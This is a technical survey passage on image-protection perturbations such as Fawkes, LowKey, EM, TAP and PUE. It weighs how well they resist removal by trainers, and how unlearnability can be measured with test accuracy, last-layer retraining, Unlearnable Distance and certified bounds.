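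In the half-and-half test, accuracy was 23 points lower with the Bayes-error method than with EM, but the average difference across all the mixtures was only 8 points. When every image was protected, EM gave the lower accuracy, at 20.50%. None of the 2026 mixing experiments described above included the Bayes-error method, so they provide no independent check on the 69.68% figure.

#### Dropping the images

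A trainer who can identify the protected half could leave it out and return to 91.16% accuracy. This would be easy if the protected images came from one source. With a clean test set, the trainer could train once with that source and once without it, and would easily notice the 21-point gap. Picking out individual photos from thousands of accounts would be harder. The filtering method of Yu and colleagues relies on a model fitting protected images sooner than clean ones, and images that overlap with other classes might not follow this pattern. A trainer with some trusted clean images could train a model on those and discard whatever it confidently misclassifies, though this would also remove some unusual but unprotected photos.

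The trainer may not need to discard any images. Adversarial training on a fully protected collection reached 74.5%, which is higher than the result of ordinary training on the half-clean mixture.

If the trainer drops the protected images, a protector who wants to ruin the model fails, but someone who only wanted their photos left out of training gets what they wanted. Images that damage the model might even serve that person better than images that contribute nothing to it, because the trainer has a reason to remove damaging images.

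## Can protection last once the images are public?

A trainer who leaves protected photos out of this year's model can keep the files and try again next year, while the protector can no longer change those copies. In 2021 Radiya-Dixit and colleagues argued that this puts people who perturb their face photos in a losing position, however good the perturbation is.

### The argument from time

Their argument has four premises:

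1. A published perturbation is fixed. Once someone has copied a photo, the protector can't strengthen the perturbation on that copy.
2. The trainer moves second. They choose a training method after collecting the photos and can keep it secret, whereas most protectors rely on a public tool that the trainer can try out.
3. Old photos of a face stay useful. A model trained on photos of someone at 20 can reliably recognise them at 30.
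4. Recognition methods improve, and the trainer can apply a new method to old photos.

A perturbation therefore has to defeat every method that anyone develops while the face is still recognisable, but the trainer needs only one that works. *SoK: Anti-Facial Recognition Technology* (2021), a survey by members of the team behind the protection tool Fawkes, largely supports this. It found no tool that gave strong protection against recognition systems that keep changing, and it notes that a modern system needs only one clean reference picture. Clearview once identified someone from a picture that showed them as a faint reflection in a mirror.

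The one-round game described earlier ends after the trainer has trained and tested one model. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues replace it with a game of many rounds. In each round the protector publishes new altered photos, and the trainer adds them to the collection and can train on any part of it. Both can change their methods between rounds. The best accuracy available to the trainer by round t is

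max over j ≤ t and g in G_t of A(g; X′_j)

Here X′_j is the set of photos published in round j, G_t is the set of training methods known by round t, and A is the accuracy on new photos of the person. Later rounds add photos and methods but remove none, so this maximum can only rise or stay the same as long as the face hardly changes.

Suppose someone protects their 2026 photos with one tool and their 2027 photos with a better one. In 2028, a new model can learn from photos protected with the first tool but not the second. The trainer uses the 2026 photos and ignores the rest, so the better tool has not helped the person who used it.

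This is why Radiya-Dixit and colleagues deny that there is an arms race, in which each side could respond to the other's last move. A protector can't fix an image saved on someone else's disk the way a software company can patch a program after someone finds a flaw. By contrast, a person who wears specially patterned glasses in front of a camera can adapt to the recognition system, because it is already in place.

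The formula assumes that the trainer can tell which method works. This is hard with only protected photos, but easier if the protection tool is public, because the trainer can run it on photos of celebrities, train on the results, and test the model on clean photos of the same celebrities.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues add that even a perfect perturbation would come too late for most people, because a trainer could restrict the training set to photos posted before the first face-protection tools appeared. This argument is hard to dispute for adults who spent the 2010s posting under their own names, but it doesn't apply to someone who had no labelled photos online before those tools appeared.

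### Tests of Fawkes and LowKey

*Fawkes* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2020) introduced a free tool for altering face photos. People had downloaded it more than 500,000 times by April 2021. LowKey, a similar tool with a web page for uploading photos, followed in January 2021.

Both target a company that identifies people with a finished network, called a feature extractor, which converts a photo x into a list of features φ(x). According to *SoK: Anti-Facial Recognition Technology*, Fawkes assumes that the company then trains a small classifier on the features of its labelled photos, while LowKey assumes that it looks for the nearest matches among them. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues used nearest-match identification in their main tests. The company stores the features of its labelled photos and gives a new photo the name attached to the closest one:

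name(x) = name of the stored photo x_i with the smallest ‖φ(x) − φ(x_i)‖

Fawkes and LowKey alter a person's labelled photos so that their features are far from those of the person's ordinary photos. A new, unaltered photo of that person is then closer to somebody else's labelled photos than to their own.

Nearest-match identification involves no training on these photos, so unlearnable examples would do nothing against it, and an error rate for Fawkes does not predict how well EM or TAP would work.

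Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested the tools on FaceScrub, which has more than 50,000 pictures of 530 celebrities. In each test, one person protected all their stored pictures at the tool's strongest setting, and the other 529 protected none. The researchers measured how often the system misidentified new, unaltered pictures of the protected person, and repeated this for 20 different people. The tools clearly worked against a system with an ordinary extractor called WebFace, where the error rate was 55–77% for protected people and 8% for unprotected ones.

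The tools stopped working once the extractor had been trained on their output. The researchers ran the tools on pictures of 265 of the celebrities, using the newer version of Fawkes for only 50 of them, and trained the extractor further on both the altered and unaltered pictures. The error rate for recognising protected people was then no higher than average. The researchers note that this could happen by accident, because many people have both protected and unprotected photos online, and a company that trains on both trains its extractor to ignore the difference.

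A separate detector distinguished altered from unaltered photos with 99.8% accuracy for LowKey and for Fawkes at its strongest setting. A company could use such a detector to keep only someone's unaltered photos. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues also worry that the police might take an interest in people whose photos show signs of protection.

#### Newer models

Changing the extractor was enough to defeat some of the tools, even when the new extractor had not been trained on their output. The original Fawkes substantially raised the error rate only for WebFace, the extractor it used as a surrogate. Version 1.0, from April 2021, caused a 100% error rate on its new surrogate, Celeb1M, and also worked on several older extractors, but it failed against one called MagFace. LowKey worked against MagFace but gave little protection against a version of CLIP that the researchers had adapted to faces. It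 raised that model's error rate from about 8% on clean pictures to 16%, so the model still identified LowKey users five times in six.

These face results mostly show that perturbations often fail on models they were not designed against, whether or not those models are newer. MagFace came out a month before Fawkes 1.0, CLIP came out in the same month as LowKey, and the original Fawkes already failed against older extractors. The results are therefore weaker evidence about the effect of time than they seem.

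A test on ordinary photos gives more direct evidence about future networks. The researchers altered ImageNet photos to fool four networks available in 2015, with a budget of 16/255, and tried them on later networks. A ResNet-101 from December 2015 classified 76% of the clean photos correctly and 8% of the altered ones. For a vision transformer from October 2020, the figures were 83% and 57%. Five years of progress had removed most of the effect, although nobody had designed the newer network to resist these changes, and the alterations still lowered its accuracy by 26 points. The test altered the pictures being classified, not the training pictures.

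The clearest support for the many-round argument is that updating Fawkes didn't help people whose earlier photos were already public. When someone had protected half their pictures with the original version and half with version 1.0, the Celeb1M extractor had an error rate of only 6%, compared with 100% when all the pictures had the newer protection.

#### One unprotected photo

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues found that a single unprotected photo among otherwise protected ones was also enough to break the tools. This happens because nearest-match identification needs only one stored photo with roughly the right features.

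The Fawkes team had already seen this weakness. Shan (2025), in *Protecting and Empowering Stakeholders in Today's AI Ecosystem*, reports a test in which the company trains a classifier on both protected and unprotected photos of the person. Protection succeeded less than 39% of the time once more than 15% of the photos were unprotected. The team then tried adding a second account under another name, with pictures altered to have the features of the user's real face. This kept the success rate above 87% with up to 31% of the photos unprotected, provided the user knew which extractor the company used. When the user knew only that it was one of four, protection succeeded more than 65% of the time on average. However, few people would maintain a second account for years.

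### Which parts apply to unlearnable examples

The damage from a single clean photo depends on nearest-match identification, so it can't be assumed for a classifier trained from scratch. The premises about time still apply there. EM dates from 2021, and by 2023 UEraser could undo almost all of its effect. When REM appeared in 2022, anyone who had already published EM-protected photos could not convert the copies others had collected to REM. Switching would not have helped for long, because UEraser also works on REM.

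The premise that old images stay useful is strongest for faces. A 2021 photo of a truck is still useful for training, but if its protection causes trouble, a trainer can easily find other truck photos. A company that wants to recognise a particular person needs photos of that person, so it has a reason to keep trying to get past the protection.

A trainer can also use the protection tool to counter unlearnable examples. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues point out that this is easier than ordinary adversarial training because published perturbations are fixed, while those in adversarial training keep adapting to the model.

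### Learning to undo a public tool

In *BridgePure*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested how much a trainer can learn from a protection tool without knowing how it works. They assume the trainer has many protected images, a few unprotected images of the same kind, and access to the tool. The unprotected images must not be originals of the protected ones. They might date from before the owner began using protection, or come from a friend's camera at a party.

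The trainer runs the tool on the unprotected images to get before-and-after pairs. Wang and colleagues call this protection leakage. A generative model learns from the pairs to turn a protected image back into something close to the original, and it can then clean the rest of the collection.

The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on 40,000 CIFAR-10 images after this cleaning. Training on the originals gave 94.01%.

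| Method | Not cleaned (%) | 500 pairs (%) | 1,000 pairs (%) | 4,000 pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EM | 23.79 | 93.64 | 93.73 | 93.87 |
| LSP | 13.85 | 93.76 | 93.84 | 93.93 |
| AR | 13.52 | 93.86 | 92.48 | 93.56 |
| OPS | 13.67 | 93.31 | 93.49 | 93.50 |
| NTGA | 12.87 | 94.07 | 93.94 | 93.93 |
| REM | 20.96 | 84.34 | 92.69 | 93.50 |
| TAP | 9.51 | 86.81 | 87.62 | 92.91 |

With 500 pairs, one for every 80 protected images, five of these seven methods lost almost all their effect. Against LSP, 100 pairs were enough to reach 93% accuracy. More pairs were needed on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes and where 100 pairs restored accuracy on LSP images to only 50% and 200 pairs to 69%, compared with 74.27% for training on the originals.

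Clean images help a trainer even without the tool. When Wang and colleagues mixed 500 of them into the protected CIFAR-10 set, accuracy averaged 49.3% over nine protection methods. Using the tool to make pairs from the same number of images gave 91.9%, so most of the gain came from access to the tool.

Faces gave similar results. On photos of 100 people, EM lowered accuracy from 87.84% to 1.72%, and 500 pairs brought it back to 87.80%. But 500 pairs means an average of five clean photos per person, and a company with that many clean photos of someone could probably recognise them by nearest match without cleaning anything.

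#### Limits of the result

The trainer has to know which tool the protector used, because a model trained on pairs from one method generally removed little of another method's protection. The images in the pairs also have to be similar to those being cleaned. With pairs from CIFAR-100, cleaning restored accuracy on CIFAR-10 to more than 90% for LSP and OPS, whose patterns are regular, but only to 32.16% for AR and 30.22% for REM. With pairs from CIFAR-10, accuracy on CIFAR-100 did not exceed 60% for any method.

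Wang and colleagues also made some of the pairs in a way that favours the trainer. They computed the sample-wise EM and REM perturbations for the protected and leaked images in a single run, whereas someone who queries a tool later would start a new run and might get different patterns. They checked this for class-wise EM, OPS and TAP by preparing the protection without the leaked images. Accuracy with 500 pairs was still 93.98% for EM and 92.99% for OPS, but 80.20% for TAP. They did not check REM, so its figures are less certain. The CIFAR results also come from the best of four settings, and a trainer would have to find that setting by testing on some of the clean images.

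### What protectors can do about it

#### Secret settings

A tool could give each user secret random settings, so that a trainer who queries it learns to undo only the perturbations it makes for that trainer. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues raise this possibility in a footnote, noting that existing tools didn't do this and that designing such a method was an open problem. Wang and colleagues recommend secret parameters or random seeds. The weak transfer between methods suggests that secrecy could help if the settings change the perturbations about as much as switching methods would.

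Varying the protection without keeping it secret doesn't seem to be enough. When Wang and colleagues applied one of five methods at random to each CIFAR-10 image, accuracy was already 61.60%, which is poor protection, and 500 pairs raised it to 93.14%. Secret settings also don't protect against a trainer who waits for a model that is insensitive to all such patterns.

#### Ownership checks

A service could also refuse to protect images that the user doesn't own. Wang and colleagues suggest that an art-protection service keep a register of verified styles and let each artist protect only work in their own style. They advise against offline programs, because the developer can't control who runs them.

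This would make it harder to get pairs for a particular artist, but it seems less promising for faces. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues trained an extractor on some people's photos, and it resisted the protection on other people's, so a company could pay a few hundred volunteers to submit their own photos for protection. Checking ownership would also require users to show the service their faces and identity documents, even though they want to avoid face recognition. No service can recall the copies of Fawkes that people have already downloaded.

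#### Data that lose value

Protection only has to last as long as the images matter. In a survey by the developers of Glaze, a tool for protecting artists' styles, more than 81% of artists said their style had changed over their career, and half of those were less concerned about theft of their old styles. More than 40% of the artists with work online expected to add at least 25% to it each year. If they protected all the new work, at least a fifth of their online portfolio would be protected after one year. Photos of faces usually need protection for longer, because most people's faces don't change the way an artist's style can.

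Shan also reports that training on the tool's output, which defeated Fawkes, did not defeat Glaze. Artists still judged the protection successful more than 88.7% of the time. Shan's explanation is that a weakened perturbation may fail to fool a classifier but still visibly spoil a generated picture.

Other removal methods did better. In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024), Hönig, Rando and colleagues found that Glaze 2.0 protected no better against their methods than the previous version, though they tested the update on only one artist's work. According to *GLEAN* (2024), Glaze's developers then released version 2.1, which they said was more resistant. In 2025 Wang and colleagues removed the visible effects of version 2.1 using five or ten pairs of paintings, again by one artist. Each update could protect new uploads for a while, but not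 the paintings that mimics had already saved.

Research on perturbations designed to survive removal is at an early stage. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) presents one for image generators, but the protector needs full access to the model involved.

#### Protection as a cost

When Fawkes came out, Ben Zhao, one of its developers, expected some countermeasures in the short term but a significant long-term role for such tools, according to UChicago CS, the developers' department at the University of Chicago. Shan makes a more modest case in a 2025 thesis, accepting that a future method may expose images protected today but defending the tools because they raise the cost and risk of unauthorised training and give people with little power some leverage.

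How much leverage protection gives owners depends on how the work of removing it grows with the number of pictures. Retraining an extractor on a tool's output has to be done only once, however many people use the tool, so it would hardly trouble a large company. BridgePure, however, has to process every picture. On one high-end graphics processor, it took about a day to train and then 138 seconds to clean 64 ImageNet photos, or about two seconds each. At that rate, a million photos would take 25 days, and a billion would take 68 years, or 25 days on a thousand processors. A company that wants general training data might well skip protected photos to avoid that much processing, and many owners want only that. A company looking for one person would have to clean only forty photos, which takes under a minute and a half once BridgePure is trained.

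### Accuracy tests and false confidence

A test accuracy of 20% is good evidence that the images are protected against the training methods researchers tried. This is useful if the trainer is known to train once with standard methods and then delete the images, but it doesn't limit the accuracy that later methods could reach. If some countermeasure gives 94%, the failure is permanent for images already published with that perturbation, because no later discovery can make those files unlearnable again.

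Researchers could learn more about durability by keeping sets of protected images and testing new models on them every year. Small annual risks add up. If there were a 10% chance each year that someone defeats a given perturbation, the chance that it still works after ten years would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The 10% is illustrative, and EM's record suggests that the real risk has been higher.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues warn that protection tools can leave some people worse off. Someone who would never have put photos online may post them because they trust the tool, and when the protection fails, a company has labelled photos of them. The researchers did not measure how often this happens, but it is plausible given how the tools are publicised. BGR ran the headline *This Free App Protects Your Photos From Facial Recognition* on an article demonstrating Fawkes on Windows 11, which Microsoft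 released after Radiya-Dixit and colleagues had published their results. Glaze's developers, however, say they have repeatedly told artists that their tool is not a permanent solution.

Accuracy tables compare protected photos with unprotected ones, so they are little help to someone who would otherwise have posted nothing. For that person, posting photos with even a very good perturbation adds risk compared with posting none.

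## Does low test accuracy mean that nothing was learned?

A ResNet-18's final layer scores each class from 512 features. If those features separate cats from trucks but the final layer scores the classes wrongly, the model does badly on the test set even though it has learned features a trainer could use. TAP's below-chance accuracy suggests that this can happen.

The test score may be enough for an owner who only wants the company's product to fail, but an owner who doesn't want their pictures to inform a model at all also needs to know what the model's features contain.

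### Retraining only the last layer

In 2023 Sandoval-Segura and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on protected CIFAR-10 images for 60 epochs and saved a copy of the network after each. They froze each copy, discarded its final layer and fitted a new one to 5,000 clean training images. For comparison, they did the same with an untrained network, which reached 35.97% accuracy, so even random features are of some use.

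The table gives the highest accuracy that any of the 60 copies reached with a new final layer.

| Perturbations on CIFAR-10 | Ordinary accuracy (%) | After retraining the last layer (%) | Gain over the untrained network (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 7.96 | 69.99 | 34.02 |
| Random noise, class-wise | 10.03 | 66.79 | 30.82 |
| AR | 13.77 | 58.73 | 22.76 |
| EM, class-wise | 14.49 | 34.09 | −1.88 |
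| OPS | 15.35 | 47.70 | 11.73 |
| EM, sample-wise | 24.56 | 39.56 | 3.59 |
| LSP | 25.75 | 43.31 | 7.34 |
| REM | 26.86 | 41.02 | 5.05 |
| NTGA | 40.78 | 57.12 | 21.15 |

TAP, which gives the best protection as measured by ordinary accuracy, left the most useful features. Judging by features instead doesn't simply reverse the ranking, because class-wise EM did well by both measures and NTGA did badly by both.

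With AR and random noise, the useful features appeared in the first few epochs and then deteriorated. For random noise, stopping early and keeping the original final layer gave almost the same accuracy as using a new one. With TAP, the features improved throughout training. The last copy of the network reached nearly 70% accuracy with a new final layer, although its accuracy with the original layer was below chance.

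Some of what a TAP model learns may not come from the owner's pictures, because TAP adds features that its surrogate learned from clean images. The retraining test can't separate these added features from those the model learned from the original pictures.

TAP also left useful features in three other networks, where retraining gave accuracies between 64.73% and 71.70%. The result for AR depends much more on the network. A vision transformer trained on AR images reached 60.53%, 23 points above an untrained one, but a GoogLeNet scored 8 points below its untrained version. On SVHN, EM also left features worse than random ones, giving 26.76% accuracy compared with 32.05% for random features, while TAP's features gave 87.06%.

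Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also make a weaker argument. After retraining, every protected model had a lower test loss than the untrained network, which they take as a sign of useful features. But the untrained network is an easy baseline to beat. Its loss was 2.379, worse than the 2.303 it would get by giving every class the same probability, probably because its new final layer was overconfident after fitting just 5,000 pictures. Class-wise EM had a lower loss than the untrained network but also a lower accuracy.

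#### What the trainer gains

A trainer with 5,000 clean labelled pictures could train a whole network on them. In Fowl and colleagues' tests this gave 82.30% accuracy, though Liu and colleagues got only 68.78% with a different recipe. With 10,000 clean pictures, Huang and colleagues reached 84.30%. Compared with these figures, the 69.99% from TAP features is unimpressive, and most of the other methods gave far less.

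Retraining only the final layer might be more useful to someone with just a hundred clean pictures, because that layer has about 5,000 parameters, while the whole network has about 11 million. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues used 5,000 pictures throughout, so their results don't show whether this is true.

The experiment is therefore better evidence of leaked information than of commercial gain. Even so, the leak could matter for face verification, which doesn't use the final layer. EM disrupted verification when every photo was protected, and it leaves poor features in most of these tests. TAP might disrupt verification less than EM does, even though models trained on TAP images have lower ordinary test accuracy. However, the features measured here describe general classes such as "cat", and high accuracy after retraining doesn't mean that a model has stored private details from any one photo.

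#### A measure that disagrees

Zhu and colleagues estimated mutual information at 0.712 for clean images, 0.640 for EM, 0.587 for TAP and 0.562 for AR. By this measure, TAP and AR disrupt the features more than EM does, yet they left more useful features.

Both results can be right, because a network may react strongly to the perturbation and still extract something useful from a picture without it.

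MI-UE reduced accuracy to the level of guessing but mutual information only to 0.497, about 70% of the clean value. This doesn't mean that 70% of the information remains, because Zhu and colleagues first reduce the features to one dimension, and the four estimators they tried gave different values, although the broad trend was the same.

### Other tasks

A model can fail at one task and still learn another from the same pictures. Ye and colleagues tested this on Taskonomy, a collection of indoor photos with labels for many tasks. They trained one network on four tasks at once: recognising the type of scene, finding keypoints, estimating depth and dividing the picture into segments. Existing protection methods, including EM, OPS and AR, did little harm to performance, with changes close to those from random noise.

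Weak protection on depth is not very surprising, because the right answer is a separate number for each pixel, which a pattern that stands for "kitchen" can't predict. But the perturbations also hardly harmed scene classification, the kind of task they are meant to disrupt. Since protection was weak on every task, the experiment doesn't show that protection fails specifically in carrying over from classification to other tasks. Ye and colleagues suspect that the tasks conflict, so that no single perturbation can serve as a shortcut for several at once.

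Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025) provide a useful check in *MTL-UE*, because all their tasks are classification. They used CelebA, a collection of face photos with 40 yes-or-no labels each. They protected the photos for the first few labels, then for increasingly more, and trained some networks to predict all the chosen labels and others to predict only one. As labels were added, most protection methods became more effective at first, then less effective. With all 40 labels, these methods had almost no effect on the single-label networks.

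Adding tasks can weaken protection even when every task is classification. Forty yes-or-no labels have 2⁴⁰ possible combinations, or about 1.1 trillion, so the protector can't give each combination its own pattern. Averaging 40 patterns, one per label, makes them interfere with each other. Giving each label its own patch of the picture worked better, but the patches shrink as labels are added. Yu and colleagues instead train a generator that combines a learned code for each label into one perturbation. This protected better than the earlier methods and can leave chosen tasks learnable, but the protector still has to know which labels the trainer will use.

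Qu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Generate Cross-Task Unexploitable Examples*, returned to Taskonomy with newer methods, including CUDA, and again found no large and consistent drop across tasks. They propose a generator that needs only the picture, which would suit an owner who can't guess the trainer's labels. During its training, each update goes through a trial:

1. Make a provisional change to the generator that improves protection against a model for one task.
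2. Test the changed generator against a model for a different task.
3. Use the result to correct the change before making it permanent.

Another term favours solutions that still work after small changes to the generator's parameters. Qu and colleagues report much larger drops in performance than with earlier methods. The approach is promising, but researchers can only test it on the tasks they think of, and a trainer may have other tasks in mind.

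### Sharpness-Aware Learnability and Unlearnable Distance

Ye and colleagues also propose a measure that doesn't depend on how a task is scored. They treat the training loss as a landscape, where each position is a set of parameters and the height is the loss. A small change in the parameters changes the loss a lot where the landscape is steep but very little where it is flat, so flat regions give training only small gradients to follow.

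Sharpness-Aware Learnability (SAL) measures this steepness for one layer at a time:

SAL(θ_l, t) = max over v of | L(θ_l + v) − L(θ_l) |, where ‖v‖ ≤ 0.05

Here θ_l denotes the parameters of layer l after epoch t, v is a change to them, and L is the average loss on the training images. The other layers stay fixed during a ten-step search for the v that increases L most.

Unlearnable Distance turns these values into one number for a dataset:

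1. Train a network on clean images and calculate SAL for each layer after each epoch.
2. In each epoch, sort the values into a high and a low group and take the point halfway between the two group averages. The average of these points over all epochs is the threshold.
3. Train the same kind of network on protected images and count how many layers exceed the threshold in each epoch.
4. Divide the average count by the average count for clean training.

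A distance of 1 means that the same number of layers count as learnable as in clean training, and a lower distance should mean better protection. On CIFAR-10, an average of 3.32 layers counted as learnable for clean images and 0.62 for EM, which gives EM a distance of 0.187.

| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10 distance | Accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes (%) | ImageNet distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
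| EM | 26.52 | 0.187 | 1.20 | 0.011 |
| REM | 30.26 | 0.464 | 4.90 | 1.280 |
| DeepConfuse | 18.51 | 0.301 | 5.00 | 1.828 |
| TAP | 29.85 | 1.639 | 1.20 | 2.269 |
| LSP | 10.23 | 0.343 | 4.40 | 1.796 |
| OPS | 11.98 | 0.157 | 3.30 | 1.430 |

Distance and test accuracy differ most clearly for TAP. On ImageNet, TAP and EM both reduced accuracy to 1.20%, close to guessing, but TAP's distance is 2.269 and EM's is 0.011. Ye and colleagues conclude that TAP doesn't make images truly unlearnable, because models trained on those images keep learning the wrong things. Last-layer retraining supports this conclusion, but not the distance result for OPS, which has the lowest distance on CIFAR-10 but left more useful features than EM, REM or LSP.

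The ImageNet results are harder to accept. Five of the six methods have a distance above 1, so by that measure their models learned more than the clean model did, yet none classified more than 5% of the test images correctly. Ye and colleagues take this as further evidence that accuracy is a poor guide to unlearnability, but it is at least as good a reason to doubt the distance.

#### Does the distance measure what it should?

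Ye and colleagues validate the distance with countermeasures, which should raise it by making images learnable again. For EM, JPEG compression raised it from 0.187 to 0.373. But adversarial training lowered it to 0.120 and UEraser to 0.127, although both methods are among the best ways to recover accuracy from EM images. Cutout raised the distance most, to 0.470, but made no real difference to accuracy on EM in Qin and colleagues' benchmark.

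Adversarial training is the most awkward case for the learnable-layer measure. The average number of learnable layers was 0.40 for EM images and 7.14 for clean ones, which suggests that the model learned almost nothing from the protected images. But in Sandoval-Segura and colleagues' tests, the same kind of training gave 85.64% accuracy on EM images and 87.16% on clean ones. The validation is therefore stronger evidence against the measure than for it.

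One possible reason is that SAL uses the loss on the protected training images. EM makes that loss very low by design, and the loss surface is often flat where the loss is low. SAL may therefore partly measure how easily a model fits its training set, which is weak evidence of how it will perform on clean images.

Ye and colleagues also make an error in comparing networks. For TAP and OPS, they divide every network's counts by ResNet-18's clean count. With each network's own clean count, TAP's distance is 1.69 instead of 0.584 on a vision transformer, and 6.04 instead of 1.256 on a ResNet-50. The corrected distances no longer show the fall with stronger models that they observed for TAP.

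### Certified bounds on accuracy

All these measures describe networks that somebody has already trained, but a protector would rather have a limit on accuracy that also covers future networks. The Bayes-error method doesn't supply one, since Zhang and colleagues prove only that their estimated error on the altered images doesn't fall. *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2024) does bound accuracy on clean test images, but only for a restricted set of networks.

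Some restriction is unavoidable. The set of all possible parameters includes those of a network trained on clean pictures, so a limit that covered every set would have to allow about 95% on CIFAR-10. Wang and colleagues consider the neighbourhood of one surrogate instead, using a technique called parametric smoothing:

1. Train a surrogate on the protected images. Call its parameters θ̂.
2. Add a random number to every parameter, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and measure the resulting network's accuracy on clean test images.
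3. Repeat this 1,000 times and sort the accuracies from lowest to highest.
4. Find the accuracy that a share q̄ of the networks do not exceed, with a small upward correction because 1,000 is a limited sample.

The share comes from

q̄ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + η/σ)

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and q is the probability with which the bound should hold. η is how far the centre of the random cloud may move from θ̂.

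Suppose q = 0.9, σ = 0.8 and η = 1. Then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, η/σ is 1.25, and Φ(2.53) is about 0.994. If 99.4% of the networks around θ̂ score at most 13%, then at least 90% of the networks around any centre within a distance of 1 also score at most 13%. This is because a small shift of a normal distribution can change the probability of any set of networks by only a limited amount.

#### The certified scores

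Wang and colleagues also designed perturbations to lower the bound. Their method, PUE, works like class-wise EM but adds random noise to the surrogate's parameters while computing the perturbations. The noise is meant to make the pattern mislead many networks with parameters close to the surrogate's. With the settings in the example, the bound for PUE on CIFAR-10 was 13.43%.

The published scores of 14.33% for EM and 13.65% for OPS include an adjustment for differences in the surrogates' starting accuracy. This adjustment is reasonable for comparing how much accuracy the noise can add, but limits on accuracy have to be read from the unadjusted scores, which are 13.39% for EM and 13.93% for OPS. The bound gives no real reason to prefer PUE to ordinary EM.

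The limit also applies to the test images used to calculate it. If the protector has only a sample of 5,000 similar images, Wang and colleagues add five percentage points to the limit.

#### Which networks does the bound cover?

The bound holds for networks made by adding random noise to parameters near the surrogate's, and up to 10% of those networks may exceed it, but a trainer doesn't choose parameters at random. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.8 moves the network a distance of about 0.8 × √11,000,000, or 2,650, in a random direction. Training moves it in a direction chosen to lower the loss, so a much shorter move can change accuracy far more.

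Wang and colleagues argue that real networks still fall inside the certified set. They trained ten ResNet-18s from different random starts on PUE images and found that individual parameters differed between networks with a standard deviation of only 0.01, well within the range of the noise. Over 11 million parameters, however, these differences add up to a distance of about 33, far more than the permitted shift of 1 and far less than the 2,650 of a typical random draw. Separately trained networks therefore resemble neither the shifted centres nor the random draws, and the guarantee provides little information about them.

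Extending the set is difficult. With 1,000 draws, η can be at most about 1.3 times σ. A larger σ allows a larger η, but too much noise ruins the networks, so they all score badly regardless of the images. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off.

#### How tight is it?

To test how close the bound is to the best achievable accuracy, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the surrogate on 10,000 clean pictures while limiting how far its parameters could move. Accuracy rose only from 10.68% to 12.98%. Even fine-tuning on the test pictures gave just 15.31%, so the bound is quite tight around this surrogate.

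However, the surrogate is unusual because it had learned to tolerate noise in its parameters. When Wang and colleagues trained a network on PUE images in the ordinary way, the same fine-tuning raised accuracy from 11.62% to 72.37%, with most of the recovery within a distance of 1. As with last-layer retraining, this is not worthwhile for the trainer, but it shows that a network with low test accuracy can lie close to much more accurate ones.

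A trainer can exceed the 13.43% bound without clean pictures. On PUE images, Mixup gave 24.66% accuracy and a set of automatically chosen augmentations gave 35.33%. Adversarial training gave 85.03%, compared with 84.97% for the same training on clean pictures, so PUE had no effect there. These results don't contradict the theorem, because the resulting networks lie outside the set it covers, but they show that a protector can't promise users that accuracy will never exceed the bound.

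### Choosing a measure

A protector who claims only that a company's classifier will fail can rely on test accuracy, provided the tests include strong countermeasures. To claim that a model learns nothing from the images, the protector also needs to at least retrain the model's last layer and test the model on other tasks. Unlearnable Distance isn't yet reliable enough to resolve conflicting results from these tests.

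| Measure | Question answered | Data needed | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean test accuracy | Does the model, as trained, classify new pictures correctly? | Clean labelled test pictures | Useful features behind a misleading final layer |
| Last-layer retraining | Can the model's features tell the classes apart? | Clean labelled pictures for retraining, and others for testing | Whether the protected pictures add anything to what the clean ones could teach |
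| Tests on several tasks | Do the pictures still help with other uses? | Labels and clean test pictures for every task | Tasks that nobody has tested |
| Mutual information | How much do a network's features for clean and protected versions have in common? | Both versions of the same pictures | Whether the features are useful |
| Unlearnable Distance | How many layers still strongly affect the training loss? | Clean and protected training sets, with a full training run on each | Accuracy on clean pictures, including recovery by adversarial training |
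| Certified bound | How accurate are randomly altered networks near a surrogate likely to be? | Protected training pictures, a surrogate and clean test pictures | Networks that a trainer reaches by other training methods |
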